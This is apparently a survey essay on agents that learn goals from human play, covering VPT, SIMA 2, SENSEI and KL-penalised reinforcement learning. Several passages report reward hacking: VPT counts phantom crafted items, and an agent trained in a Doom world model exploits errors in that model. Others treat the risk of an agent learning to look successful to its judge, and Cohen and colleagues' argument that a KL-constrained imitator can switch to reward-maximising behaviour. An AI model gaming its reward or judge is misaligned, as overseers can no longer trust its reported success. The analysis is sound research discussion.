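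Mirror can reproduce the visible results of another player's actions without copying the key presses. In two Atari games where it followed frames from an expert program, it scored 10% and 25% higher than the expert. The expert kept pressing the fire button when this had no effect. Cloning its actions would have copied these wasted presses, but Mirror could leave them out.

### Does self-generated play widen the human sample?

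A robot's own play can include results that are rare in human play, partly because robots are clumsier than people. *PlayWorld* compared six hours each of human demonstrations, human play and autonomous robot play. For the robot play, a vision-language model proposed tasks and a vision-language-action model attempted them, sometimes overnight. The robot did not start from a policy cloned from human play.

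When the researchers plotted camera images from the three datasets by similarity, the human data clustered around successful handling. The robot's play was spread more widely and included more missed grasps, slips and collisions. World models trained on the robot's play predicted these events better. For missed grasps, a standard measure of the visual difference between predicted and real frames was 0.066 for the model trained on robot play, 0.071 for human play and 0.080 for demonstrations. All three models predicted successful attempts about equally well.

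A skilled operator may make too few mistakes to teach a model what mistakes look like. But most of the robot's play consisted of very similar movements, so the researchers had to change the order of the training data for the model to learn from the rare events. The robot's play included more kinds of failure, but many of the tasks were ordinary human ones, such as stacking an object or pushing it forward.

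A clone can also narrow the ways in which an agent pursues its goals, even when the person's play was varied. In simulation, *PlayPolicy* compared a clone that always gives the same action in the same situation with one that samples from several possible actions. The two predicted the person's actions almost equally well. But when they played alone, the first reached 87.6% of the possible orientations and made only 55.4% of the possible changes from one orientation to another, while the second reached 98.8% of the orientations and made 84.2% of the changes. *PlayPolicy* does not report these figures for the human recording, so it is unclear whether either clone covered more than the person did.

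It is less clear whether self-generated play also changes the goal distribution. Suppose a person at the desk spends 40% of their attempts on the drawer, 35% on the block and 25% on the buttons. A clone starts these activities equally often but succeeds 80% of the time with the drawer, 40% with the block and 90% with the buttons. Of the changes it completes, 47% involve the drawer, 20% the block and 33% the buttons. If a second clone learned only from those successes and had the same success rates, the block's share of completed changes would fall to 11%. Easy activities would gradually replace difficult ones, even without any preference for easy activities.

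None of the systems here repeats the process in this way. The play policies in *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* and *PlayPolicy* learn only from people, and Mirror's planner stays fixed while the action model improves. This keeps each system close to the human sample, but more practice doesn't give it new goals. Even a single round could change how often each behavior occurs, but no one seems to have compared how often a person and a clone open the drawer, move the block and press each button.

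## How does a self-directed agent choose its next goal?

PlayPolicy's robot hand and the Minecraft agent Mirror get their goals from people, but a self-directed agent has to decide for itself what to practise. It can base this choice on an intrinsic reward, a learned model of what people find interesting, tasks that another model proposes, or an explicit model of the goals people invent. These approaches differ a great deal in what they take from human data.

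### Curiosity alone

An agent driven only by intrinsic reward takes no goals from people. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares such agents with human explorers in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game from the OMNI experiments. The analysis covers 24 adults and 26 children aged at least eight. The players watched a short video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them the game's objective, and they saw no score.

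Each agent trained for a million steps. One, NovelD, was rewarded for crossing from familiar situations into unfamiliar ones, and another, APT, was rewarded for visiting varied states. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with a hand-written reward for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements, such as placing a crafting table. They scored everyone on five measures: the share of achievements unlocked per episode and overall, how broadly and deeply players worked through the tree of achievements, and how much of the map they visited.

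Adults scored higher on average than NovelD and APT on all five. Twenty minutes of play is only about 6,000 steps, and the agents needed over 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar performance. The agent with the hand-written reward matched adults on achievements per episode, which is almost exactly what its reward measured. So the learning algorithm could handle the game, and much of the problem was what the intrinsic rewards encouraged.

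Lidayan and colleagues then computed three quantities that researchers often use as intrinsic rewards. They described each state by what the player was facing and carrying, and by any rise in health, food, water or energy.

State entropy measures how varied a player's states are:

H = −Σₛ p(s) log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of visits that went to state s. It is zero for someone who faces grass with empty pockets the whole time, and log 8, or 2.08, for someone who divides their visits equally among eight states.

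Information gain measures how new the player's actions are. A player who has tried an action N times in the same state has a total gain of log(1 + N), so the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds only 0.10. The researchers averaged these gains over all the steps in an episode.

Empowerment measures how much the player's choice of action affects what happens next:

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s),

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If four buttons reliably produce four different results, empowerment is log 4, or 1.39. If all four do nothing, it is zero. The researchers estimated it from what each player had actually experienced and added it up over all states.

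People with higher entropy (variety) and empowerment (control) unlocked more achievements, but information gain did not predict achievements. This is probably because pressing every button in front of a patch of grass counts as gaining a lot of information, even though almost none of the buttons does anything there. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a useful reward early in exploration and control a better one later.

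This is a sensible suggestion for designing agents, but the correlations don't show that people were pursuing entropy or empowerment. Picking up an item often unlocks an achievement, and it also creates a new state because it changes what the player is carrying. Anyone who makes progress, for whatever reason, will tend to have high entropy. Total empowerment has the same problem, since it grows as a player tries more actions in more states. Some children also stopped early, which could have lowered their achievements, entropy and empowerment together.

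Changing the reward would be more informative than measuring more players. Researchers could train one agent on each quantity, using the same representation of states, and see which agent explored most like a person. Results from the present agents can't settle this. APT was rewarded for reaching varied states, yet its entropy was lower than that of the other trained agents, perhaps because its reward was based on a different representation from the one used to calculate entropy.

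Many of the players also knew things the agents didn't, because 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before. Someone who knows Minecraft can head straight for a tree without being especially curious about it. The gap between adults and agents therefore reflects both what people wanted to do and what they already knew.

Some players said their goals aloud, such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for the researchers to analyse, those who voiced goals more often unlocked more achievements per episode (correlation 0.8). The sample is tiny, and the adults didn't show this pattern. Still, the finding is a reminder that people often explore by picking an outcome and pursuing it.

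### A learned sense of what is interesting

A robot at a desk can go on finding new ways to wave its arm for a very long time. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, tried to fix this by adding a reward for scenes that GPT-4 rates as interesting. Unlike OMNI, which asked a language model about written tasks, their method works from images. It has four steps:

1. An agent explores using Plan2Explore, an existing method that rewards uncertainty. Several predictors guess what will happen next, and the reward is high where they disagree.
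2. GPT-4 receives pairs of images from this exploration and picks the more interesting one in each. The researchers used 200,000 pairs for Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, and 100,000 for each of two levels of the dungeon game MiniHack.
3. A small network learns to give the preferred images higher scores.
4. A new agent explores, using both the network's score and its own uncertainty as reward.

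In the usual version of the third step, the network's scores R imply that image o₁ beats image o₂ with probability

exp R(o₁) / [exp R(o₁) + exp R(o₂)],

and training makes GPT-4's actual choices as probable as possible. The exploring agent then receives

r = r_int + β r_unc,

where r_int is the predicted interest of the scene and r_unc is the disagreement among predictors. The weight β is small in dull scenes and large once interest passes a high percentile of recent values. The agent therefore heads for something promising, such as the drawer, and experiments when it gets there.

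Both parts of the reward matter. In one MiniHack level, the agent has to carry a key to a chest and open it. An agent rewarded only for interest often reached the chest with the key, then stayed beside it without opening it. Standing there already scored highly, and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

With both parts, the agent picked up keys, opened locked doors and finished the levels more often than Plan2Explore. On the desk, it handled most objects more than Plan2Explore, which mostly just stretched its arm, but these results come from only three runs. When the MiniHack agent was later given a task, it started from the world model it had built while exploring and learned faster than an agent using the same algorithm from scratch.

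The human contribution here is GPT-4's idea of what is interesting, which comes from text and pictures that people made rather than from anyone's play at this desk. But the researchers also told GPT-4 in their Robodesk instructions that holding an object, pressing a button or opening the drawer was interesting and that a retracted arm was not. To test whether the agent needed this list, they had GPT-4 describe the scene from a picture and suggest for itself what would be worth exploring. The resulting agent handled the objects about as often. However, it apparently still learned from pairs that the researchers had pre-selected with hand-written rules about interesting scenes, so it still depended partly on their judgement.

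GPT-4 also made some associations unrelated to exploration. It sometimes returned content warnings for MiniHack images. The researchers suspect this happened because the character's horned helmet looked satanic, so they replaced him with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

The first round of exploration strongly influenced which objects the agent favoured. In that round, Plan2Explore's stretching arm happened to hit the sliding cabinet and an upright block. When the researchers labelled that data with hand-written rules instead of GPT-4, the new agent concentrated on the same cabinet and block. With a richer set of starting data, it spent more time on the ball, the flat block and the drawer. GPT-4's labels led to similar tendencies but fewer interactions overall.

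One way to reduce this dependence is to repeat the labelling on what the improved agent has seen. *sensei icml rebuttal*, a page of additional results from the project, describes a second round in a Pokémon game. Unlike the first-round reward, the reward learned after this round distinguished a gym, which matters for progress, from a museum, which doesn't.

### Tasks from another model

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent whose tasks, unlike LiFT's, can change as it improves. The agent plays 3D games by looking at the screen and controlling a virtual keyboard and mouse.

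The agent started as Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini, and learned from people playing seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments. Some people played freely and afterwards described what they had been doing. Others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The agent then practised tasks that a program could check. To come up with many of these tasks, the team placed people at random points in a game and asked them to suggest things to do nearby.

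After this training, SIMA 2 can continue in a new game without further human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and sets a task that the agent can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 counts as success.
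4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the task setter can use the scores to concentrate on weak skills.

The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game not used in training. They first kept the tasks fixed, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

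These gains are less certain than they look, because Gemini's score was used both to train the agent and to test it. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human comparisons of recorded attempts, but only on a small dataset. An agent could raise its score partly by learning to look successful, as the robots in *SOLE-R1* did.

The full loop, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, provides better evidence. The team told Gemini to favour skills needed to progress in ASKA, and the tasks it chose eventually got SIMA 2 past an early difficulty with the crafting menu. When people then gave the agent instructions as it played, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, which is hard to do merely by looking competent on video.

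SIMA 2 also practised in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. It trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores, again assigned by Gemini, rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised.

Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2, which builds on Gemini, came close to human performance on such tasks after that training, so its skill with the controls must come almost entirely from recorded play and the practice that followed.

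SIMA 2's wider knowledge seems to come mostly from Gemini. It follows instructions in French and in emojis, although all its gameplay training was in English. It also completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, a game it wasn't trained on. SIMA 1, an earlier agent trained on gameplay without Gemini, completed tasks in only two. The two agents differ in other ways, so Gemini may not account for the whole gap.

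In the self-improvement loop, Gemini sets the agent's practice tasks, guided by the researchers' prompt. Nothing in the paper suggests that this task setter had learned from the recorded play. The recordings still influence the tasks indirectly, because the setter looks for tasks that the agent can probably do, and the agent's abilities depend on what people did in the training games. Replacing Gemini's tasks with ones drawn from the recordings would show how much the choice of task setter matters, but the team reports no such comparison.

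### A model of the games people invent

Researchers can ask people to invent goals instead of inferring them from behaviour. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) placed people in a simulation of a child's bedroom, with balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each person to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers collected 98 usable games and translated each by hand into a short program.

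In one simple game, the player throws balls into a bin. The game's program adds to the score each time the player holds a ball, the ball then moves freely, and it ends up in the bin. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a description and a measure of success, and such a program supplies both. It can also express goals that a picture of the finished scene can't, such as throwing the ball from a particular rug.

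The games reflect strong common sense. People proposed games that involved throwing balls and stacking blocks. A few involved throwing blocks, but none involved stacking balls. People also reused a small number of ideas. The programs contained 126 distinct structures. The five most common accounted for nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once.

To generate new games, the researchers first learned a score for how human-like a program is,

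f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where φ(g) lists 89 features of game g and θ gives each a weight. Some features describe the program's length or whether its parts fit together. Two check 382 recordings of people acting in the room to see whether anyone had ever brought about the conditions that the game requires. Recorded play thus helps rule out impossible goals, and without these two features the model did substantially worse.

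The weights come from comparing each human game g⁺ with 1,024 damaged versions of the invented games, made by replacing a random part of a program with something else. Training minimises

L = −log [exp f(g⁺) / (exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g⁻))],

where the sum runs over damaged games g⁻. MineCLIP's loss has the same form, with mismatched transcripts in place of damaged games.

A search program then fills an archive of 2,000 slots, each for a different mixture of activities, such as one kind of throwing and two kinds of stacking. It repeatedly picks a game, alters it, and keeps the new version if its slot is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. The search starts from random programs rather than human games. The 98 human games would occupy 47 of the slots.

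A hundred people then rated nine games each on seven questions, without knowing where the games came from. Generated games from the same slots as human games did about as well as the human games on every question. Generated games from slots with no human game were rated harder to understand, less fun to play or watch, and less human-like, but not significantly less creative. Some of these games combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing a golf ball and arranging blocks.

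The tie between human and generated games is encouraging, but it may overstate how similar they are. Raters often disagreed, which makes small differences hard to detect. For both kinds of game, they also read descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, which could have removed some of the oddities in how people explain their own games.

Aiming for human-likeness may also make games less creative and less difficult. Raters found this of the games that the model scored higher, though they also found them more fun and more human-like. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the score favours the most typical games. They didn't train an agent to play the new games, so nobody knows whether practising them would teach an agent more than simpler goals would.

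### Human frequencies and human approval

An agent can be human-like in its choice of goals in two quite different ways. It might choose each goal as often as people do in the same situation, so that its goal distribution is q(g | s) = p_human(g | s). Or it might generate goals by some other means and favour the ones people would recognise as worthwhile, so that

q(g | s) ∝ e(g | s) h(g, s),

where e is how often the agent would try g without any human influence and h is how strongly human judgement favours it.

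The person at the desk spends 40% of their attempts on the drawer, 35% on the block and 25% on the buttons. A robot exploring by itself spends 10% on the drawer, 50% on the block, 20% on the buttons and 20% waving its arm. If a filter rejects the waving and accepts everything else, the robot spends 12.5% of its remaining attempts on the drawer, 62.5% on the block and 25% on the buttons. It now does only things a person might do, but it still tries the drawer much less often than the person does.

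SENSEI is a filter of this kind, but it gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. Its agents preferred the cabinet or the ball largely because of e, the earlier exploration. Intrinsic reward alone has no h.

SIMA 2's task setter may at first propose tasks more often if they are common in Gemini's training data, but it then shifts towards tasks the agent does badly. In the earlier stage of training, the mix of tasks was closer to how often people do them, since the tasks came from people's suggestions and from goals that players had reached in the recordings. But asking people for several suggestions makes the mix more even, because someone who nearly always starts by chopping wood still has to name other tasks. The team also removed tasks that people couldn't finish within a time limit.

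Davidson and colleagues' model learned directly from human goals, but its archive doesn't reflect how popular those goals were. Each slot holds one game, whether ten people invented something like it or nobody did. An agent that drew games from the archive at random would get the kinds of game that people in the study came up with only about 2% of the time (47 draws in 2,000). The researchers also tried assembling game programs from parts, using each part as often as people did. These games scored much worse, presumably because popular parts don't always make a coherent game.

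None of these methods chooses goals in proportion to how often people pursued them. Policies cloned from play, such as those in VPT and PlayPolicy, come closer in their behaviour, though they don't explicitly choose goals. A self-directed agent could choose goals in those proportions by finding moments in a recording that resemble its current situation and sampling a goal from what the person did next.

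Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the agent is for. It would help a household robot practise what people in the house do, but would also keep the robot opening a drawer it had already mastered. A filter, by contrast, could let through a goal that nobody in the recording had tried, such as balancing the block on the edge of the drawer, because people would recognise it as a challenge.

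## How much of the human prior survives reinforcement learning?

A policy cloned from human play starts with human habits. Reinforcement learning then changes it according to a reward, which may come from a game, a video-text reward model or the agent's own curiosity. This can strengthen a habit, leave it unchanged or destroy it. Designers can slow the change with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy, often a frozen copy of the cloned one.

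### What a penalty does to a rare goal

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among goals. Let p₀(g) be the human prior for goal g, r(g) the reward for choosing it, and π(g) its probability after training. With a KL penalty, training maximises

J = Σ_g π(g) r(g) − β Σ_g π(g) log [π(g) / p₀(g)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the prior, and β sets its price. To find the best π, define

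π*(g) = p₀(g) exp(r(g)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(g) exp(r(g)/β) over all goals. Substituting this into J gives

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π equals π*. The new probability of a goal is therefore proportional to its prior probability times exp(reward/β).

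The table applies this to a goal that people pursue 0.1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for that goal and 0 for all others.

| β | exp(1/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12.9% |
| 0.145 | about 990 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 95.7% |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a choice the agent makes occasionally into one it makes nearly every time. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so we learn little from knowing that an agent was penalised for leaving human behaviour unless we also know β and the size of the rewards. If the prior probability of a choice is exactly zero, its new probability is also zero, for any β and any finite reward.

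The human prior also survives among goals that earn the same reward. The person at the desk chose the drawer 40% of the time, the block 35% and the buttons 25%. If the block now earns a reward of 1 and β is 1, its share rises to 59%. The drawer falls to 25% and the buttons to 16%, but the ratio between them is still 40 to 25.

### Small changes add up

Most agents choose an action at every frame, and the penalty applies to each choice. The total divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so it can be large even when the average per step is tiny.

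VPT acts 20 times a second, or 12,000 times in ten minutes. Over that time, an average KL divergence of 0.001 nats per step (the unit when using natural logarithms) adds up to 12 nats. Making a behaviour with prior probability p certain requires log(1/p) nats, so 12 nats can make a behaviour certain even if its prior probability is only e⁻¹², or about 6 in a million.

The agent can also concentrate the change in a few steps. Suppose a trick takes five actions, and the cloned policy would choose each one only one time in ten when it is needed. Making all five certain adds 5 × log 10, or 11.5 nats, to the KL divergence from the clone. The agent could then behave exactly like the clone in the other 11,995 steps.

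### Training VPT to make a diamond pickaxe

After the cloning stages, Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train VPT to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. The agent earned reward for each item on the way, up to a set quantity for most items. A crafting table was worth 1, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. Training took about six days and covered 1.4 million episodes, or more than 26 years of game time.

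The researchers compared four runs. They had fine-tuned the early-game policy in the table on videos of people's first few minutes in a new world.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward, and no reliable log collecting |
| Cloned from general web video | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game | Yes | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
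| Early-game | No | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, with a stall after 100,000 episodes |

Contractors with the same goal and time limit made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent was therefore more reliable than the contractors as far as finding diamonds, but much less reliable at making the diamond pickaxe.

Despite the failure from scratch, an agent can learn to find diamonds without human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a version of Dreamer that did so, and every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. But they made blocks easier to break, because an agent that picks actions at random struggles to hold a key down for long. Human data helped VPT overcome this difficulty. How much an agent needs a human prior therefore depends partly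 on its controls and its learning algorithm.

The two runs that began from different human data show a further limit. The general policy never learned to smelt iron, probably because its chance of doing so was too low even when it had the materials. The formula for π* gives the best policy under the penalty, but training can reinforce only what the agent happens to do. A policy that smelts iron in one episode out of a billion has about a 1 in 700 chance of doing so at least once in 1.4 million episodes.

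In a preliminary comparison, the team also started reinforcement learning from the policy trained on house-building. This policy earned more reward than the early-game policy at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron. The choice of human recordings evidently still affected the results after many years of simulated practice.

### How strong was VPT's penalty?

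The penalty in these runs was

L = ρ KL(π_pt ‖ π_θ),

where π_pt is the frozen starting policy and π_θ is the policy in training. The coefficient ρ started at 0.2, and the program multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 training iterations. It therefore halved roughly every 1,400 iterations and ended near 0.027. Baker and colleagues had found that a high coefficient prevented the agent from learning to earn reward, while a low one failed to protect its skills. Their schedule protects the skills early on and lets the agent depart further from them later. The penalty was still about 14% of its original strength when training ended, so the run doesn't show what the agent would have done without any pull towards the early-game policy.

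This penalty also runs in the opposite direction to the one in the formula for π*. It averages over what the starting policy would do, so it punishes the agent much more for dropping old behaviour than for adding new behaviour. With ρ at 0.2, the goal that people pursue 0.1% of the time would reach about 80% at the optimum, compared with 12.9% under the other penalty. Even a goal with a prior of zero could reach 80% if the agent somehow discovered it, so "never if the prior is zero" depends on the direction of the penalty. These figures are for a single choice among goals and don't predict VPT's behaviour, since its penalty applies to thousands of key presses and mouse movements.

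The run without a penalty is the main evidence that VPT needed one, but that run also differed in other ways. The team lowered the learning rate for it to about a seventh of the usual value, after trying five settings, because the agent didn't even learn to collect logs at the usual rate. The penalty normally replaces a bonus for varied actions, and this run apparently lacked that bonus too. The agent may have stalled because it lost skills, learned too slowly or explored too little. Each result also comes from a single training run.

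### Why an agent forgets skills it will need

Baker and colleagues think the agent stalled because it lost skills. While learning to collect logs and make planks, it lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe, which it hadn't yet had a chance to use. No reward had discouraged making pickaxes. One network controls all the agent's behaviour, so training it on one activity can damage its ability at another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

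*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an agent can forget pretrained skills during fine-tuning. In the first, the agent already has the skills for the later part of a task but lacks one it needs earlier. For example, a robot can pick up a cylinder and put it down, but its new task requires it to open a drawer first. While it practises with the drawer, it forgets how to handle the cylinder.

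In the second case, the agent is a slightly inaccurate clone of a competent player. Its small mistakes add up, so it rarely reaches the later stages. The skills it needs there decay while training corrects the early mistakes. VPT is probably an example, since its videos included people smelting iron but the agent almost never got that far in its own attempts.

The researchers tested remedies in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. They started with a cloned policy that scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, but when they added a penalty for departing from the original policy, it scored over 10,000.

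The policy had learned its prior from 115 billion steps played by AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules, rather than from human play. The experiment shows that a penalty can preserve copied skills, and there is no obvious reason why skills copied from people would behave differently. But the experiment didn't test whether human preferences survive.

Reinforcement learning can bring an agent closer to the player it was cloned from. The clone rarely left the first level of the dungeon, while AutoAscend went much deeper. After training with the penalty, the agent's progress through the levels looked more like AutoAscend's. The clone had skills that its mistakes had kept it from using, and reinforcement learning let it use them.

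The best way to keep an agent from forgetting its earlier behavior depends on where it needs that behavior. In NetHack, the best method penalized the agent for departing from its earlier policy in the states it visited during new training. The same method failed in a four-stage robot task, where the earlier policy could do only the last two stages, because it made the robot imitate that policy in the first two as well. Storing states from the earlier training and applying the penalty there worked better. The robot then completed all four stages 80% of the time, while ordinary reinforcement learning from the same earlier policy did no better than training from scratch.

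### What remains of the human player?

Before reinforcement learning, VPT picked flowers, hunted, swam and looted villages. The diamond-trained agent is far more predictable. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that it goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs, and then works through the other items. It seems to have lost much of the variety of human play but kept a recognisably human route to a pickaxe.

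But the route alone doesn't show that the human prior survived. The agent also earned reward for logs, planks and tools in that order, so an agent trained without human data would probably go to a tree too, if it managed to learn the task. More informative tests change the situation so that the usual first step is no longer the best one.

In an informal test, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth about 20 times as much reward as a log. It chose the tree in the first attempt and the diamond in the second. In another test, they gave it enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first try, it dropped the logs and went to look for trees, as if a habit had overridden its goal. This didn't happen again for more than 500 episodes. In most of the other episodes, the agent used the logs and carried on, so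 it could usually skip a step it no longer needed.

A third test showed a stronger habit. The researchers held a villager in brown clothes still under some leaves, and the agent punched him to death in about 30% of episodes, apparently because he looked like a tree trunk. They describe this as pursuit of an unintended goal, but its goal could also still have been to collect logs, and it mistook the villager for a tree. They didn't repeat the test with the policy from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the habit came from human videos or from 1.4 million episodes of reward for wood.

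In an informal study posted on an online forum, researchers tried to teach VPT to make an iron sword in five phases, each rewarding different materials. They varied the penalty and the learning rate over several orders of magnitude, but the agent either kept its old behaviour or deteriorated into wandering around. They took this as a sign of an inner optimiser, meaning that the network had acquired its own goals during earlier training and was pursuing them instead of the new reward.

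Simpler explanations fit at least as well. A strong penalty would keep the old behaviour in place, and a weak one would let the agent forget its skills. Baker and colleagues found these same two failures when they set the coefficient too high or too low. The agent also had little practice. Each phase lasted 10,000 game steps in ten copies of the game, which is at most 100,000 steps, compared with VPT's 16.8 billion.

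The rewards may also have caused trouble. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 points for dying, so it lost as many points by dying as by staying alive for 25 seconds without finding anything. If dying ended an attempt, an agent that rarely found anything would have had little reason to stay alive.

The old behaviour was not purely human either. According to most of the study's write-up, the starting model was the version of VPT that had already been trained with reinforcement learning to get diamonds. It had therefore already had years of simulated practice at turning iron ingots into pickaxes. In the sword experiment, the penalty compared the agent with the policy from the previous phase, not with the original clone. The agent may have been retaining behaviour it learned from OpenAI's reward.

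Evidence for an inner optimiser would require the agent to keep pursuing an old goal by new means after the researchers blocked the usual ones, like a robot that hooks the top edge of a drawer when its handle is taped down. The study did not test for this. In another experiment, the same kind of starting model did respond to a new reward for exploring and staying alive. The researchers say it got better at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters, though they give no success rates.

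In a third experiment, the agent was rewarded only for collecting items, and it never learned to eat or build a shelter. Daylight in Minecraft lasts about ten minutes and a new world normally starts in the morning, so VPT's ten-minute training episodes would have ended around dusk. If so, the agent hardly ever saw a night in 26 years of practice. Whatever it had learned from people about surviving one would have gone unused, and a penalty that applies only in the states the agent visits would not have protected that knowledge.

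### A crafting table that doesn't exist

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen an action that earns reward without achieving the intended result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a loophole in VPT's reward. A player can click on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and close the inventory before the game has moved the materials into place. The item then appears in the inventory, and VPT's reward program counted it even though the player hadn't crafted it and couldn't use it.

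The agent that started from general web video learned to collect the reward for a crafting table without having one, so it couldn't go on to make a wooden pickaxe. The agent that started from the early-game policy didn't learn to do this. The researchers suspect that it was more likely to craft items properly from the start because it had been trained on so many examples of people doing so.

The formula for π* suggests why this would help. If real and false crafting earn the same immediate reward, that kind of penalty preserves the ratio of their probabilities. An agent that starts with mostly real crafting will keep getting usable tables, discover the later rewards, and learn that false crafting doesn't lead to them, while an agent that starts with little real crafting may never learn this.

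The anecdote conflicts with the original paper, however. Dharna and colleagues say that the agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, but Baker and colleagues report that the agent trained from general web video learned to mine iron ore, which requires a working stone pickaxe. The two accounts may describe different runs, so it is uncertain whether the loophole caused the weaker result in the original paper.

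### Practising inside a model of human play

Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, uses a human prior without practising in Minecraft itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a world model to predict what happens next in recorded play. They then clone a task-conditioned policy from the recordings and train the same network to predict rewards. The agent then practises inside the world model, with a frozen copy of the cloned policy as a behavioural prior.

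During this practice, the program sorts the states into D⁺, where things turned out at least as well as expected, and D⁻, where they turned out worse. The policy minimises

L = (1 − α) × [average of log π(a | s) over D⁻] − α × [average of log π(a | s) over D⁺] + β × [average KL(π ‖ π_prior)],

with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The first two terms make disappointing actions less likely and successful ones more likely. The third keeps the policy near the clone. It runs in the same direction as the penalty in the formula for π*, so it is very costly for the agent to adopt an action that the clone would practically never take. But the value of 0.3 can't go straight into that formula, because training uses only whether an action did better or worse than expected and ignores by how much.

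According to Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, purely from recorded data. They also report that it did much better than the VPT policy trained without practice while using a hundredth of the data, so it clearly went beyond simple imitation.

The human prior probably also keeps the agent where the world model is accurate. Dharna and colleagues recount an older experiment in which an agent trained inside a learned model of the shooting game Doom found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. These worked in the model but not in the real game. Recordings of people show what follows from ordinary human actions, so an agent that stays close to those actions should run into fewer such errors.

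Dreamer 4 also starts each imagined attempt from a moment in the human recordings, so it practises more often from situations that people were often in. The recordings would have this influence even if β were zero.

### Staying close to a clone without staying close to people

A penalty compares the agent with a model of people. That model may give some probability to actions no person would take, and reinforcement learning can make those actions more likely. Early versions of VPT, for example, did nothing far more often than the players they learned from. A penalty for departing from such a model would have made this inactivity harder to correct through reinforcement learning.

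Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this problem can be much worse. They first observe that KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance. Two towns that are each a mile from a third are at most two miles apart, but an agent and a person can each have a tiny divergence from the same clone while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Suppose the person never pushes the block off the desk, and the clone does so 0.1% of the time. An agent identical to the clone has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never does.

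Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every behaviour a computer program could produce. It gives more weight to shorter programs and updates the weights as it watches people. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the human data. Now add instructions telling it to switch, after some event E, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. If E has never happened, the original and the altered program have made identical predictions so far. No amount of past data can favour one over the other.
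3. The altered program is longer, so the imitator gives it less weight. But if E and the reward are simple to describe, the extra instructions are short and the difference is limited.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives a meaningful probability to the switch. The agent can make the switch certain for a limited total penalty, then follow the new policy for as long as it likes.

If the extra instructions took 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least one in a million, and making the switch certain would take about 14 nats. Real instructions would be longer and so take more nats, but the number wouldn't grow with the time the agent spent on its new behaviour. More human data would help only by making simple, unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

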